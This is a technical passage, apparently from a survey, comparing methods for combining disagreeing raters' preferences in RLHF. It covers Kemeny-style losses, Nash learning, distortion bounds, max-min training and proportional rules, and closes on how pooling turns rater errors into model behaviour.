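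The main proposals give different results for the earlier example, in which 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose each rater values her first choice at 2, her second at 1 and her last at 0, and the chatbot is not constrained to stay close to a reference model.

| Method | What the chatbot answers | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
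| Standard reward model | Always B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Majority rules and Nash learning | Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Proportional to first choices | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Best for the worst-off group | A a third of the time, B two thirds | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Separate models | A to the 60%, B to the 40% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages depend on the assumed values. If A were worth 4 to the majority instead of 2, always answering A would give the highest average of any single chatbot.

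### Following the majority

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep ordinary reward-model training but replace the loss. One of their losses aims at Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts as few of the raters' judgements as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

σ( −(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / τ )

where a small τ makes the curve steep. The loss is close to 1 if the reward model puts the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 if it puts the pair in the right order, and the size of the gap hardly matters. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards a wide gap between B and C, because every rater agrees about that pair, and widening the gap lifts B above A. The new loss gains almost nothing by widening a gap that is already in the right order, so A comes first.

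An and colleagues name a second loss after Copeland's rule. They prove that it finds the majority's side for any single pair. Over many pairs, however, it gives more weight to those with larger majorities, whereas Copeland's rule counts every win equally. If the curve is steep enough, this loss minimises the same total as the Kemeny loss.

They tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five to nine options, with a separate score for each option. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the Kemeny loss always ranked the Condorcet winner first, while the Bradley-Terry loss often didn't. These results are for the best possible fit, which a real reward model might not reach. Like KTO's curve, the Kemeny loss levels off at both ends, so training may do little to correct badly misordered pairs.

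Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. The developer trains a model to predict which of two outputs raters prefer, then looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy. In practice, the developer trains the policy against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues explain that for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, this produces what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, as with X, Y and Z earlier, it picks each answer a third of the time.

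Nash learning has the advantage that raters never prefer another policy to the one it finds. It is also less sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Adding paraphrases of C can make a standard reward model rank B first, but the lottery still picks A because A beats every other answer head to head. In closer contests, near-copies can change the lottery. The main drawback is that answers preferred by a minority can disappear. With two answers and no penalty for leaving the reference model, an answer never appears at 49.9% support and always appears at 50.1%.

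### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by how well they serve the average user. They assume that each output gives each user a utility between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model with rationality parameter β. For each method, they calculate the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. They call this ratio distortion, a term from voting theory that does not refer to distorted judgements.

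If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

no matter how many users take part. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10.

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. A fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining users get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every answer then wins 50% of its comparisons, so the special answer doesn't stand out in the data, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08. This happens because a utility difference of 0.1 already makes a user pick the better answer 62% of the time, and a difference ten times as large raises that only to 99%.

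Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for RLHF without a reference model is higher than this limit but no higher than its square, which is 6.4 when β is 5. DPO has the same worst case as RLHF in their analysis. The result also applies to public rankings such as Arena's, where the top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

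Staying close to a reference model can make RLHF's worst case far more severe. Suppose most of the comparisons raters see include an excellent answer that the reference model almost never produces. A policy that stays close to that model can then only choose between a mediocre answer and a poor one. For 97% of users, the excellent, mediocre and poor answers are worth 1, 0.2 and 0. For the other 3%, the poor answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. At β = 5, the poor answer beats the excellent one 3.6% of the time, while the mediocre answer beats it 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the poor answer above the mediocre one, and the policy gets an average utility of about 0.03 instead of the 0.19 it would get from the mediocre answer. In a similar example at β = 10, average utility is 500 times lower than it could have been. Nash learning avoids this mistake because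 users prefer the mediocre answer to the poor one in 71% of direct comparisons.

These are worst cases, and the most severe ones occur only when the compared outputs are a very different mix from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match. Their measure also assumes that one user's utility of 0.5 counts for as much as another's, which we cannot confirm from comparisons.

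### Protecting the worst-off group

Average utility can be high while a small group gets nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, follow the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. They train a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly adjust the policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. They find the groups with an algorithm that assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats.

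In a small test, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced positive, short ones. A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters from two groups and to judge the results. The table gives percentages, with win rates measured against the model before preference training.

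| Size of the two groups | Reward model's accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, one reward model | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| 2:1, one reward model | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| 6:1, one reward model | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| 10:1, one reward model | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

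A single reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than random guessing once the other group is twice its size. The advantage of max-min training is less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the max-min model on evenly split raters, so the fair comparison is with the first row. With only 50 test prompts, the eight-point lead for the second group could be due to chance. The algorithm sorted every simulated rater into the right group, but it was given the number of groups in advance.

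*Max-min* training also depends on numbers that raters' choices don't reveal. In the example with three answers, it gives A a third of the time because both groups then get 1.33. If the developer adds 1 to every value for the minority, none of the minority's choices change, but the minority looks better off and the policy gives A two thirds of the time. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare the groups' scales. Group size makes no difference, so with the original values the policy would still give B two thirds of the time if the split were 99 to 1. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as one of two common approaches to diverse preferences but adds that it has notable practical limitations.

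### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the policy to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and nobody ranks B first. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then half the raters rank B first.

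Comparisons do set a ceiling. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, at most 40% can have B as their first choice. Kim and colleagues therefore take each answer's worst head-to-head result as its ceiling and give the answer a probability of

its ceiling / sum of all the ceilings

In the main example, the ceilings are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the first choices exactly. When every comparison is a tie, each ceiling is 50% and the policy gives each answer a third, including the one that nobody ranks first.

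The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. Raters who want A can make it win under the Borda count by claiming to prefer C to B. Under this rule, the same lie would raise C's ceiling to 40% and reduce A's share from 60% to 43%.

But no rule can both guarantee every group's favourite some share and always choose the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided how often the policy recommends it by the share of people who rank it first, and they used the lowest of these ratios as their measure of proportionality. RLHF's choices beat a random film 77.8% of the time and Nash learning's 77.1%, but both had a proportionality of 0. The proportional policy had a proportionality of 0.49 and a win rate of 59.9%. An adjustable setting moves the policy gradually from proportionality towards choosing the Condorcet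 winner.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model. On questions about favourite colours, DPO had a win rate of 85.7% against the original model and a proportionality of 0, compared with 61.6% and 0.09 for the proportional method. On more ordinary prompts, where raters wanted different styles, the proportional method raised proportionality from DPO's 0.38 to 0.50 with only a small loss in win rate, from 84.8% to 84.0%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers in the style test, which adds noise to both figures.

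### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A developer can also decide later how to combine raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output. In the example, it would ideally show that A is worth 2 to some people and 0 to others, while B is worth at least 1 to everyone. The developer can then choose the output with the highest average score, avoid outputs that some people hate, or flag the prompt as contested.

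One comparison per rater may not be enough to learn such a distribution. If raters split evenly between A and B, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can identify the whole mix of preferences under mild structural conditions.

Another approach is to fit a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models ranking one above the other matches the share of raters who prefer it. Two models are enough for the example, one ranking the answers A, B, C with 60% of the weight and one ranking them B, C, A with 40%. This avoids sorting raters into demographic groups. A chatbot could use the set in several ways, which Halpern and colleagues trace to the pluralistic alignment literature. It could show several answers, write a consensus statement,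 follow whichever model fits the user, or pick a model at random each time. Random choice keeps variety in creative writing, but someone who asks the same medical question twice may get conflicting advice.

Personal models go furthest in keeping raters apart. No single user supplies enough ratings to train a whole reward model, so developers describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on reward components that all users share, and estimate those numbers from a handful of her choices. Personal models are easy to justify when one user wants long answers and another wants short ones, because both can get what they want. Halpern and colleagues note the risk that personal models will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

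### What pooling does to errors

All of these methods count a judgement as a vote, whether it reflects a value or a mistake. Pooling votes cancels independent errors, but it can turn a modest shared bias into a nearly certain error. Suppose 101 raters answer a factual question independently, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If the wrong answer has a confident tone that lowers each rater's chance to 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

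How much harm an error does depends on the rule for combining raters. If 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer, a majority rule always gives it and a proportional rule gives it 60% of the time. If 40% prefer it, a majority rule never gives it, but a proportional rule still does 40% of the time. A proportional rule therefore makes much more sense for questions of taste than for questions of fact.

Max-min training can protect a bias. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm groups raters by their choices, so it can't distinguish people with unusual values from people with an unusual bias. If a fifth of the raters skim the answers and pick the longer one, they may form their own group, and the policy would then pad its answers whenever that group's reward was the lowest.

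A personal model preserves a user's errors as well as her values. Someone who rewards flattery will get a more flattering chatbot than she would if her ratings were averaged with everyone else's. Her random slips matter more too. If each of her judgements is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five on the same point is right only 68% of the time. Borrowing information from other users reduces the effect of these slips, but it can bring in errors those users share.

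### Correct first or combine first?

Developers can handle both problems by working out which parts of the raters' responses are preferences before combining them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two answers, and a test with matched versions shows that padding accounts for 15 percentage points of that. If the raters disown this influence, the corrected figure is 45% and the shorter answer should win. A developer who has kept only the majority's verdict can't make this correction, because the verdict doesn't record how close the vote was.

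Whoever decides what counts as an error can also change the outcome of a real disagreement. In the PluriHarms ratings, the more consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful, so filtering for consistency would favour the side that sees more harm. Suppose 60 raters want A and 40 want B. If a filter drops 24 of the first group and two of the second, 36 remain for A and 38 for B. Under majority rule, the chatbot would switch from always giving A to always giving B, even though no rater had changed their mind.

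The alternative is to leave the responses alone and choose a rule that tolerates both errors and differences in values. A proportional rule would be much less sensitive to the filter, since A's share would fall only from 60% to 49%. But no such rule can remove an error that nearly everyone makes. If a confident tone misleads 90% of raters, a chatbot that follows a proportional rule will still give the wrong answer 90% of the time.

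It is therefore better to correct for influences that raters disown, such as answer order, padding and fatigue, before the vote. The developer should adjust the affected judgements or collect them again under better conditions, without dropping raters. Loss aversion is different because people who understand it still disagree about whether it is a mistake. Removing it before the vote would decide that question for everyone, so the developer has more reason to leave it in and limit how much any one side can impose on the others.

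Separate models are the easiest way to do that when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. Financial advice, for example, can match each user's tolerance for risk. But if a user asks for help with something that could hurt other people, those people have a stake in the answer too, so the developer still needs a common rule.
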